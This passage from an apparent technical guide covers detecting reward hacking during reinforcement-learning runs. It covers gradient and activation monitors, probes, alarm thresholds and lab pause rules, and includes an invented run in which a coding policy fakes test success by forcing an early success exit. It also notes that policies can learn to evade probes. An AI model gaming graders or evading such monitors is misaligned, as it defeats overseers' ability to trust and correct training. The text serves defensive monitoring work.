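The cluster shares in the last two columns are easier to interpret than the F1 scores, because the paper doesn't state whether F1 measures the detection of hacks or of honest responses. At step 20, labelling every response a hack would score 0.96 on the first definition, and labelling every response honest would score 0.15 on the second. The clustering methods' scores of 0.15 to 0.20 fit the second definition better. But in the groups that the paper lists for step 5, 261 of 370 responses are honest, so labelling every response honest would score 0.83 on that definition, more than GRIFT's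 0.77. The cluster shares show that, at step 5, a response from the hacking cluster was about three times as likely to be a hack as one from the honest cluster. GRIFT is therefore a good way to choose rollouts to read, but 36 per cent of its hacking cluster was honest, so it is too inaccurate to act on alone.

Wang, Pham and colleagues attribute the failure at step 20 to the imbalance between hacks and honest responses, because k-means tends to produce clusters of similar size. The method should fail for the same reason at the start of a run. If only 1 per cent of rollouts are hacks, the two clusters will probably separate honest responses by topic or style, with the few hacks mixed in. The experiments didn't test such low rates, which matter most for early warning.

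The text monitor was also a fairly weak baseline. The researchers note that it doesn't represent the best possible prompting, and a stronger model might have narrowed the gap. A supervised linear classifier trained on activations scored only about 0.5, worse than clustering the same activations without labels. This result is surprising, so it is too early to conclude that gradients are always better than activations.

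A further experiment supports GRIFT's ability to find honest responses. The researchers sampled correct responses from a partly hacked mathematics checkpoint and fine-tuned the model on those that a detector classified as honest. Of the responses GRIFT selected, 88 per cent passed the changed-hint test, compared with 71 per cent for TRACE. Fine-tuning on GRIFT's selection raised true accuracy from 30.5 to 37.1 per cent, compared with 35.0 per cent for TRACE's selection and 32.0 per cent for a random one. On code, only GRIFT's selection improved on the starting checkpoint.

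The paper gives GRIFT's runtime as 2.82 minutes per sample, compared with 10.2 minutes when every layer has an adapter and 120 minutes with full gradients. At that speed, checking one step of 2,048 rollouts would take 96 hours on one machine, and checking 256 would take 12. The figure is suspiciously high, since one gradient on a response of a few thousand tokens normally takes seconds for a model of this size, so it may refer to a whole set of responses. Timing a few rollouts first would help an engineer decide how many to check.

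### Monitors that read activations

Computing activations requires only a forward pass, and a monitor can read them while the model is still generating its response. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built such a monitor for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a benign adapter on ordinary instructions and answers, and a hacking adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that exploit weak grading criteria on harmless tasks.

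Raw activations are hard to use because the same numbers encode many concepts. Wilhelm and colleagues trained a *sparse autoencoder* for each monitored layer, a small network that converts an activation vector into a set of features. Only a few features are active at any token, and individual features often correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers then compressed the features further and trained a logistic regression for each layer to predict which adapter had produced them. The monitor averages the predicted probabilities over tokens and layers and flags a response if the mean is at least 0.5.

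The main test applied the monitor to held-out adapters trained on mixtures of hacking and ordinary examples. GPT-4o labeled which of the adapters' responses were hacks.

| Hacking examples in the adapter's training data | F1, Falcon | F1, Llama | F1, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
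| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor also worked on the mixed adapters, and its average probability rose with the share of hacking examples. However, these models learned to hack from written examples rather than through reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how many training steps of warning the monitor would give. The mixtures also contained the same kind of hacks as the monitor's training data.

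Another weakness is that the training labels identify the adapter, not whether a particular response is a hack, so the classifier could partly learn differences in style between the two datasets. *hacktrace* (2026) instead trains its activation monitor on labels of the model's behaviour in coding tasks. It also keeps all responses to a problem in the same cross-validation fold, so the monitor can't score well by recognising the problem. In that validation, combining the activation scores with features of the finished code and tests worked better than using either alone.

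In Llama, the signal was strongest early in a response's reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it grew towards the end. A monitor that reads only the first few hundred tokens might therefore work for one model and fail for another.

Averaging over the whole response can also hide a short exploit. If 20 tokens have a hacking probability of 0.95 and the other 1,980 have 0.1, the mean is only 0.11. Also logging the highest average over any 50 consecutive tokens would help catch this.

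### A monitor from an earlier checkpoint

For a long run, a monitor has to keep working as the weights change. *Representational Effective Theory* (RET), which Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) introduced in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, looks for slow patterns in the activations that might be stable enough for this. An encoder $f$ compresses the activations of a middle layer, up to token $t$, into 128 numbers called a *macrostate*. A second network, $T$, predicts the next macrostate from the current one. Training minimises

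$$\left\lVert T(f(x_t)) - \bar f(x_{t+1}) \right\rVert_1,$$

where $x_t$ stands for the activations up to token $t$ and $\bar f$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Details that matter for only one token are hard to predict, so the encoder tends to drop them and keep information about the current phase of the work. On mathematics problems, the macrostates formed groups that corresponded to phases such as setting up the problem, manipulating symbols and checking the result.

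A simple classifier on these macrostates could predict sycophancy (giving in to a user's false claim) from the first 5 to 10 per cent of a response. It did better than chance when the encoder had trained without labels, and better still when the encoder had also trained on labelled examples of the behaviour. A general summary of the model's state therefore doesn't automatically include the behaviour a team wants to detect.

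Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, then applied RET to reward hacking. He prepared a monitor on an earlier checkpoint of a coding model, without using any hacks the model itself had generated. Reinforcement learning made hacking more common in a later checkpoint, and the unchanged monitor detected it there. The monitor also located the hacking within the responses, where the macrostates moved from solving the problem to reasoning about the exploit and then carrying it out.

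This is closer to a real run than the adapter experiments are, because the hacking grew through reinforcement learning after the monitor was complete. It shows that a detector can keep working after the weights change substantially. The result comes from one coding model, so it doesn't show that detectors generally do. It also doesn't show that the monitor would have flagged the hacking before other methods did.

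A detector's reliability probably depends on whether training optimises against it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses probe scores to penalise unwanted behaviour, including reward hacking during reinforcement learning. The original probe became much less reliable when the gradient could pass through its score, even though hacking declined. It stayed largely reliable across the experiments when the gradient couldn't. In most settings, a newly fitted linear probe could still find the concept, which suggests that the concept had moved to another direction in the activations rather than disappeared. The paper also describes cases in which a concept leaves the layer entirely or remains only in a form that a linear probe can't read.

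The policy can still learn to evade a probe that lowers its reward, even if no gradient passes through the probe. The same is true of any other monitor used to lower the reward.

### Energy loss in the final layer

Energy loss, from the group behind InfoRM, is simpler to compute than the other internal signals. It is the sum of the absolute values in the hidden state entering the final layer, minus the same sum for the state leaving it. The group proposed that an excessive rise in energy loss during training accompanies reward hacking, and that penalising the rise can limit the hacking.

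There is little evidence that energy loss is a useful warning sign in the kind of run considered here. Wang, Pham and colleagues cite it among several ways of limiting hacking, but they argue that such methods mainly address superficial biases such as length and don't detect implicit hacking. They didn't test energy loss against GRIFT, and none of the other studies in this section replicates the original finding. Ordinary learning also changes the final layer, so an engineer could log energy loss but shouldn't base an alarm on it.

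The table compares what each method requires and has shown.

| Method | Data needed | Access needed | Earliest detection shown | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Rollouts and a grader, no labels | Ability to cut the reasoning and force an answer | Before step 20 in GRIFT's mathematics test, with F1 up to 0.53 | No rate available |
| GRIFT | Rollouts from each checkpoint, with 32 inspected | Weights and gradients | Step 5 of the same test, 15 steps before hacks reached 92% | 36% of the hacking cluster was honest at step 5 |
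| Activation monitor | Benign and hacking examples to train two adapters | Activations | Within a response, with no test during reinforcement learning | F1 of 1.000 on benign adapters suggests few or none |
| RET | Activations from an earlier checkpoint | Activations | A later checkpoint in which hacking had grown | No rate available |
| Energy loss | Rollouts, no labels | Final-layer activations | No lead time established | No rate available |

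### Finding hacks that nobody has labelled

A detector trained on test-editing may learn to recognize cheating in general or only test-editing. Wilhelm and colleagues' mixed adapters don't show which. A direct test is to leave one type of hack out of the detector's training data and measure detection on that type alone. Repeating this for each type found in the pre-run audit gives a rough idea of how the detector will handle a new one, though hacks from one audit may resemble each other more than they resemble a new type.

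GRIFT and TRACE have an advantage here because they don't need labelled examples of a particular exploit. The TRACE paper reports that the method discovered unknown loopholes during training. TRACE should work best on hacks that make reasoning unnecessary, such as copying a leaked answer. An agent that works for an hour and then edits the tests gets no reward if TRACE cuts it off before the edit, so its curve could look like that of an honest solution. An honest response to an easy problem may have a large area under its curve, as a hack would. Running TRACE on the starting checkpoint with the same prompts would show which problems are easy.

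A more ambitious goal is to find a precursor, something the model learns before it starts to hack. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) proposes one. A precursor would be more useful than an early detector because it could appear while the hacking rate is still zero. To establish that a signal is a precursor, researchers would also need to check that it does not appear in runs where hacking never develops.

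### Separating hacking from changed weights

A monitor's score can rise during training because the policy writes different responses or because the new weights produce different activations for the same text. An engineer can separate these causes by keeping a copy of the starting model, collecting rollouts from both it and the current model, and scoring each set of rollouts with both sets of weights. The numbers below are invented.

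| Rollouts | Flagged with starting weights | Flagged with current weights, case A | Flagged with current weights, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, from the starting policy | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| New, from the current policy | 3% in case A, 10% in case B | 11% | 11% |

In both cases, the flag rate on the dashboard rises from 2 to 11 per cent. In case A, the rate on the stored rollouts rises to 9 per cent although their text hasn't changed, so most of the increase comes from changes in the weights. In case B, the starting model also flags many of the new rollouts, so the text has changed and someone should read the new rollouts.

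The comparison can miss implicit hacking. The starting model's activations on a new response come from its own computation on that text. If the current policy has learned to use the problem ID but still writes plausible reasoning, those activations may show nothing unusual. A rise that appears only on new rollouts with current weights therefore needs further investigation, for example by changing the suspected hint and sampling again.

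A probe's threshold can also stop working while the probe still ranks responses correctly. Suppose honest responses' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1 per cent of them. If new weights raise every score by 1, the ranking stays the same, but the probe now flags 9 per cent of honest responses. In a step with 2,048 honest rollouts, false alarms rise from about 20 to 188. The threshold and its error rates are the probe's operating point, and *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) is about how it can fail after a model update. The engineer can correct the threshold by rescoring confirmed honest rollouts with the current weights, including some recent rollouts, because the policy's honest responses also change during training.

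GRIFT fits new clusters at every checkpoint, so a score of 0.6 at step 5 and a score of 0.6 at step 15 refer to different centres, and a plot of the average score over time would mean little. The share of responses in the hacking cluster isn't a hacking rate either, because k-means tends to produce clusters of similar size. A team can estimate the trend in the hacking rate by having people label a random sample from each cluster at each checkpoint, then weighting the results by cluster size.

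## Setting alarms and acting on them

Nobody can study every signal at every step of a long run, so teams need rules for picking out the readings that need attention. Each rule specifies a signal, a limit, the number of steps the signal must stay beyond the limit, and the action to take when it does. The right limit depends largely on how many false alarms the team has time to investigate.

### How many false alarms to expect

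A common rule raises an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations above its usual mean. If the readings follow a normal distribution, a healthy run crosses that line with probability 0.00135 per reading. With eight signals and 2,000 steps, the expected number of false alarms is

$$8 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.00135 \approx 22,$$

or about one every 93 steps. To get one false alarm per run on average, the team has to raise the limit to 3.84 standard deviations. For one in every ten runs, it needs 4.37.

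Training signals aren't normally distributed, though. Gradient norms and importance ratios are occasionally extreme even in healthy runs. If the readings follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard model of heavy tails, the three-sigma rule gives about 111 false alarms, and raising the limit to 3.84 sigma still leaves 55.

Successive readings of a signal are also correlated, which makes false alarms arrive in bunches without changing their expected number. The correlation also makes the signal's usual mean harder to estimate. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.9, 100 of them determine the mean about as well as five independent ones. Different signals also move together, since one batch of unusually long responses can shift entropy, KL per token and the gradient norm at once. Two alarms in the same step are therefore weaker confirmation than two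 independent alarms would be.

Some signals have no stable mean. During a healthy run, entropy normally falls and KL divergence from the reference model rises, so a reading that was extreme at step 100 may be ordinary at step 1,000.

### Persistence, baselines and replay

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several consecutive readings exceed a limit. This filters out noise that changes at every step, but not slow, harmless fluctuations. Suppose the limit is two standard deviations and the rule needs three consecutive readings above it. If the readings are normal and independent, the eight signals give about 0.2 false alarms per run. But if a reading above the limit has a 60 per cent chance of being followed by another, which is roughly what a correlation of 0.9 between successive readings produces, the same rule gives about 52 false alarms. Getting below one would take eleven consecutive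 readings, which would delay every real alarm by ten steps.

The baseline matters as much as the limit. A rolling baseline compares each reading with the most recent ones, so it adapts to gradual change, including the change the team wants to catch. Suppose KL to reference climbs by the same amount $d$ at every step, and the rule uses the previous $W$ readings. Their mean is about $dW/2$ below the current reading and their standard deviation is about $dW/\sqrt{12}$, so the current reading is

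$$\frac{dW/2}{dW/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$$

standard deviations above the mean, whatever $d$ is. A three-sigma rule never fires on this climb, however steep it is. rlwatch's *Detectors*, part of the documentation for an open-source alarm library, acknowledges that a rolling baseline "silently follows slow drift". The library still uses one for KL by default, for compatibility with older versions.

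A baseline fixed early in the run catches slow drift. It works well for signals that should stay flat, such as sampler-trainer mismatch or the share of rollouts that pass the training grader but fail an independent one. Entropy and KL change as the model learns, so an alarm that uses this baseline will eventually fire even in a healthy run. It is better to compare entropy and KL with their values at the same step in earlier healthy runs.

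Replaying a rule on the logs of past healthy runs shows how often it would have fired, without assuming normality or independence. If the team sets the limit at the highest reading from $n$ comparable healthy runs, the next healthy run will exceed it with probability $1/(n+1)$. With nine runs that is 10 per cent, but eight signals with separate limits could raise the chance of at least one false alarm to as high as 80 per cent. To keep the chance at roughly 10 per cent for the whole set, the team can express every signal in standard deviations from its healthy mean at that step, find the highest value each past run reached on any signal, and use the highest of those nine numbers as a single limit. These probabilities hold only if the new run resembles the old ones, and a different batch size or mix of prompts is enough to make them wrong.

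### The evidence behind published thresholds

The most specific public advice comes from Verma's book and from rlwatch.

| Signal | Verma | rlwatch default |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Below 0.10 for about 10 steps | Below 1.0 for 50 steps |
| KL to reference | Above about 0.5 | 3 standard deviations above a rolling mean |
| Spread of rewards | Falling towards zero | Variance above 3 times the baseline, or two clusters |
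| Spread of advantages | | Above 3 times a rolling baseline |
| Gradient norm | Spikes, with clipping at 1.0 | 3 standard deviations above a frozen baseline |
| Turns per episode | Above 1.5 times the baseline | |
| Mean reward | | 50 steps in one direction, by more than 0.1 |

The two rules for the spread of rewards detect opposite changes, but both may be useful, because low spread means lost learning signal, while rlwatch treats high spread as a sign of hacking. The two entropy limits, which differ by a factor of ten, are harder to reconcile.

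Verma writes that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks, but his logs support this only in part. In run SW1, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on software repair, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps. He counts this as 30 steps of warning, apparently from the start of the fall. But his rule fires only after ten readings below 0.10. That would happen around step 34 if entropy fell in a straight line, when it had already reached 0.03, or around step 26 if it fell by a constant percentage each step.

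A later run in the same series, SW5, collapsed between steps 18 and 22, too early for 30 steps of warning. (Verma's failure catalogue gives this run as its example of a collapse that follows about 80 stable steps, which contradicts his log.)

The limit on turns per episode comes from four runs of one unsuccessful reward method. According to Verma, the number of turns spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell. But he logged one of the four runs as crashed or unstable, another as out of memory near step 213, and a third as having learned nothing by step 250, so it seems unlikely that all of them showed a collapse in reward. He calls the factor of 1.5 a rule of thumb for these runs, not a universal threshold.

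In his most successful run, the search agent's entropy fell from 0.73 to about 0.64, so an alarm set at 0.10 would not have gone off. One run isn't enough to establish a false-alarm rate, and the chapter that makes the 30-to-100-step claim doesn't give one.

The rlwatch limit would have worked poorly on the same run. According to rlwatch's *Entropy collapse*, the detector ignores the first 20 steps, warns after 25 consecutive entropy readings below 1.0 and raises a critical alert after 50. A run that starts at 0.73 and declines would trigger the warning around step 45 and the critical alert around step 70. The documentation does suggest a lower limit for models whose entropy is normally low.

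Two other defaults have similar problems. The test for two clusters of rewards will flag almost any run whose rewards are 0 or 1, because those rewards form two clusters by construction. Read literally, the rule for mean reward will rarely trigger unless the curve is smoothed first. It requires the mean to move in one direction for 50 steps without a reversal, and the noise from drawing different prompts will nearly always interrupt the streak.

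rlwatch's public demonstrations include only one real training run, in the tutorial *TRL + GRPO end-to-end (CPU, ~5 minutes)*. The run trains GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, on 20 prompts that ask for the word "YES", with one random seed. Its learning rate is 0.01, which the tutorial describes as an order of magnitude too high, though it is 2,000 times the safe rate the tutorial recommends. The alarm fires around step 150. The tutorial's "no-false-positive guarantee" is a suggestion to rerun the script at the safe rate and see no alert. rlwatch's launch post uses a synthetic trace. rlwatch's *Playbook* claims that gradient spikes come 10 to 50 steps before the loss becomes NaN, and that spikes in the spread of advantages often come 50 to 100 steps before a gradient explosion or entropy collapse, but it cites no runs for either figure.

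### Testing an alarm fairly

Lead time means little without the false-alarm rate. The rule with 22 false alarms in 2,000 steps has a 53 per cent chance of firing between 100 and 30 steps before any given failure, even if its signals are unrelated to that failure. Someone who examined only failed runs would conclude that the rule predicts about half of them.

A fair test of an alarm needs healthy runs as well as failed ones, with several random seeds for each set-up. Researchers have to define the onset of failure and fix every threshold before they look at the test runs. They should then report how many failures the alarm caught, how many steps before onset it fired, and how many healthy runs it interrupted. An alarm after onset counts as a miss. Neither set of thresholds above comes with such a test. For hacking, the 325 runs behind SimHack would be a good place to start because they already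 have a defined onset.

The share of runs that fail also affects how seriously to take an alarm. Suppose 10 runs in 100 fail, and the alarm catches 8 of them but also fires in 18 of the 90 healthy runs. Only 8 of the 26 alarms, or 31 per cent, are real. The alarms may still be worth investigating. If ignoring a real failure means redoing 200 steps, ignoring an alarm loses about 62 steps on average, while an investigation might take only as long as five.

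Combining signals can reduce false alarms. Verma recommends treating low entropy alone as only a warning, because in some of his runs entropy fell while held-out scores improved. He would stop a run for entropy collapse only if entropy is low, rewards have almost no spread and the held-out score hasn't risen. He would stop at once for a NaN value or exploding importance ratios, and stop or roll back if KL spikes while the held-out score falls. The three-part condition for entropy collapse is better than an entropy limit alone, but the held-out comparison is noisy. If a model has truly gained one point and the team measures it before and after the gain on separate sets of 500 problems, the score will appear flat or lower about 38 per cent of the time. The condition also can't be checked until the next held-out evaluation.

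By default, rlwatch sends at most 50 alerts per run and doesn't repeat an alert from the same detector at the same severity within 100 steps. A noisy detector could still use up many of those 50 alerts before a real failure occurs.

### From alarm to cause

The first step after an alarm is to check the measurement by running the current graders and monitoring code on a stored batch from early in the run. If the results differ from the original ones, the measurement has changed, and the policy may be fine. After this check, the engineer uses the pattern of signals to choose which test to run.

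| Pattern | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| More out-of-range values, and negative advantages in correct answers | Faulty critic | Compare raw value predictions with final rewards by token position, then recompute the advantages with λ = 1 |
| Gradient norm near zero, with more groups in which every rollout fails | Broken grader or damaged policy | Submit known correct solutions. If they fail, the grader is broken |
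| Growing gaps between sampler and trainer, followed by rising entropy or gradient norm | Sampler-trainer mismatch | Score the same tokens in both programs with identical weights and compare with step zero |
| Mismatch that grows from the first update, with no change in reward | Sampler still using old weights | Compare checksums of the weights in both programs |
| Falling entropy, fewer successes in ten attempts, one wrong answer repeated | Entropy collapse | Sample failed prompts many times from the current and an earlier checkpoint, at the same temperature |
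| Training reward rises but the independent score doesn't | Hacking or memorised prompts | Run the training grader on new prompts, then repeat the disputed passes in a clean environment |
| Many format errors in evaluation and none in training | Different prompt formatting | Format one prompt with both programs and compare the text |

The last row can look like hacking, because the training reward rises while the evaluation score falls. Verma describes the problem as a difference in the chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. He also lists a bug that matches the fourth row, in which the trainer silently fails to send new weights to the sampler.

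Averages can stay normal while a run goes wrong, as they did in Microsoft's work on tool-using agents. If an agent's results are getting worse without an obvious pattern, the engineer should check the extreme values after tool calls before concluding that the run is healthy.

Verma argues for ruling out problems with the data, reward, evaluation, connections between programs, hardware and settings before investigating the optimisation algorithm. He bases this on his own runs, not on a count of failures across teams, but the order is sensible because most of these checks are quick and changing the algorithm makes the run harder to compare with its earlier stages.

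### An invented run, from alarm to checkpoint

In this invented example, a coding agent trains with GRPO on 2,048 rollouts per step. Every 50 steps, the team saves a checkpoint and runs held-out tests on 500 of the rollouts. In earlier healthy runs, the share of rollouts that passed the training tests but failed the held-out tests never exceeded 4 per cent, so the alarm fires after two consecutive readings above 4 per cent.

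| Step | Pass training tests | Pass held-out tests | Pass training tests only | Entropy (nats) | Hacks among 2,048 rollouts, counted later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 46% | 45.0% | 2.0% | 0.34 | 0 |
| 400 | 52% | 51.0% | 2.0% | 0.31 | 2 |
| 450 | 55% | 53.6% | 2.4% | 0.30 | 6 |
| 500 | 58% | 56.0% | 3.0% | 0.29 | 20 |
| 550 | 62% | 57.8% | 5.2% | 0.28 | 66 |
| 600 | 69% | 58.0% | 12.0% | 0.26 | 205 |

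The share that passes only the training tests is the first signal to change. It crosses the limit at step 550, and the alarm fires at step 600. At step 500 it is 3.0 per cent, only 1.6 standard errors above its starting value, which is not enough to justify acting. Entropy falls at its usual pace throughout, and the held-out pass rate is still rising at step 550.

The team pauses the run and considers three explanations. The held-out tests may have changed, the policy may have memorised the training tasks, or it may be hacking. Rescoring the stored rollouts from step 300 gives 2.0 per cent again, which rules out a change in the tests. The team then takes the 60 disputed rollouts from step 600 and reruns the original training tests on them in a clean copy of the environment. Fifty now fail, because they had passed by making the test program exit early with a success code. Memorised solutions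 would have passed again, so the policy was hacking. The other ten are ordinary disagreements between the two sets of tests.

Now that the team knows what to look for, it searches the stored rollouts and finds the first such hack at step 338, 262 steps before the alarm. The step-550 checkpoint predates the alarm but is a poor choice because hacks already make up 3 per cent of its rollouts. At the observed rate of growth, they would be back at 10 per cent within 50 steps if they still earned reward. The step-350 checkpoint has also trained on rewarded hacks. The 20,480 rollouts from the ten steps up to step 300 contain no hacks, so the team returns to step 300 and repairs the environment before restarting.

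A team short of compute could justify restarting from step 400, which avoids repeating 100 steps. Only 0.1 per cent of rollouts at that step are hacks, and they would earn no reward in the repaired environment. But the policy may have learned something else from the rewarded hacks, and checking for that could take longer than repeating the 100 steps.

A team also needs to have kept the clean checkpoint. Verma advises keeping only two checkpoints on the training disk and copying them to separate storage, because accumulated checkpoints can fill the disk and crash a run. Without the copies, this team would have had only steps 550 and 600 to choose from. Saving more often adds little time. In one of Verma's runs, a step that included a save took 965 seconds instead of about 735, so saving every 50 steps adds 0.6 per cent to the run.

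Before restarting, the team should check the chosen checkpoint on a large evaluation. Verma's search agent scored 66.7 per cent on about 36 trivia questions, 55.6 per cent on 500, and 44.0 per cent in a later evaluation with 500. At 36 questions, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 16 points. The gap between the two 500-question scores, which he hasn't resolved, is a reason to evaluate both checkpoints with the same code and settings.

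### Choosing a response

Pausing a run prevents further damage and gives the team time to test explanations, but it doesn't fix the problem, so the team should also set a condition for restarting. OpenAI held back a large reinforcement-learning run in August 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, restarted it on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements. For a smaller team, the condition might be a confirmed cause and a clean replay of the last batch. When pausing, the team should save the optimiser's state and the current rollouts along with the weights, since the evidence is often in the batch that set off the alarm.

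Rolling back removes what the policy has learned since the checkpoint. It works for a single destructive update or a learned hack if the team also removes the cause, as Anthropic did in February 2026. It doesn't help when the cause is in the software or the objective, which is why Dong and colleagues' restarted runs collapsed again.

Fixing the environment is the right response to hacking, and Anthropic reports renewed work to repair or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. Without a rollback, though, the repair may come too late to change the policy. If every rollout in a group uses the hack, the repaired grader gives them all 0, and GRPO has no signal to unlearn it. With eight rollouts per group, this happens in 43 per cent of groups when the hacking rate is 90 per cent, but almost never when the rate is 10 per cent.

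Changing the optimiser makes sense for unstable optimisation once other causes have been ruled out. This can be slow, as Verma's software-repair runs show. Adding Clip-Cov and a small KL penalty stopped the entropy collapse. In the next version, entropy stayed stable but the reward declined. A new way of averaging the loss, together with partial credit, gave the first stable reward signal. The run collapsed again when he scaled it up with a constant learning rate. The sixth version stayed stable to step 146 but didn't learn. He changed several settings at once in most versions, so the effects of individual changes can't be separated.

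The third and sixth versions also show the risk of fixes that make a signal look normal but leave the fault in place. An entropy bonus is the clearest example because it directly rewards the entropy being monitored. Verma found no stable setting for one in his search agent. He argues that particular overconfident tokens cause collapse, while the bonus raises uncertainty across all tokens.

When the spread of advantages spikes, rlwatch first recommends turning on advantage normalisation, which sets the spread of the normalised advantages to 1 whatever the critic is doing. Resetting the reference model returns KL to zero, and clamping removes out-of-range values from the log without correcting what caused them. Any of these changes may be worthwhile for other reasons. To tell whether one worked, the engineer needs a measurement that the change doesn't set directly, such as success in ten attempts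 after an entropy bonus, or the critic's calibration after normalisation.

A lower learning rate is a partial exception, since it can prevent further instability. According to rlwatch, cutting the rate is the right fix for entropy collapse "90% of the time", but the documentation gives no data for this. The same page is right that a lower rate won't cure hacking, because the policy will still reach the same exploit, only more slowly.

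### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes an alarm rule already in use on large training runs. Classifiers read the model's activations at every sampled token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the tool actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

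Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, calls this pause automatic, but OpenAI's wording leaves the decision to the teams. The rule is strict because the default under uncertainty is to pause, so nobody has to prove that something is wrong before stopping the run.

A monitor that checks every token needs several stages of review. A step with 2,048 rollouts of 4,000 tokens contains about 8.2 million tokens, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one token in a million would produce about eight false flags per step. If later stages dismissed 99.9 per cent of these, about 16 would still reach people over 2,000 steps. These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI's post gives no thresholds or error rates.

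The monitoring is mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored. If generating rollouts took 70 per cent of a run's compute, monitoring all of them would add about 14 per cent to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its total compute it monitors.

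The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A policy that tampers with its grader might set off this alarm, but hard-coded test answers, a faulty critic or falling entropy probably wouldn't. The time limits suit the target, because an agent that breaks into an outside system can do harm within minutes, and no rollback will undo it. In the invented run, the number of hacks took about 50 steps to triple, so half an hour would have made little difference.

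Anthropic's counterpart acts on individual tasks. According to Nolan, it automatically blocks any action that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, ends that task and alerts a person. A false alarm ends one rollout instead of pausing the whole run, so the team can set a much lower threshold for alarms. Ending these tasks also changes which rollouts reach the trainer, so the team should also track the share of blocked tasks on the dashboard.
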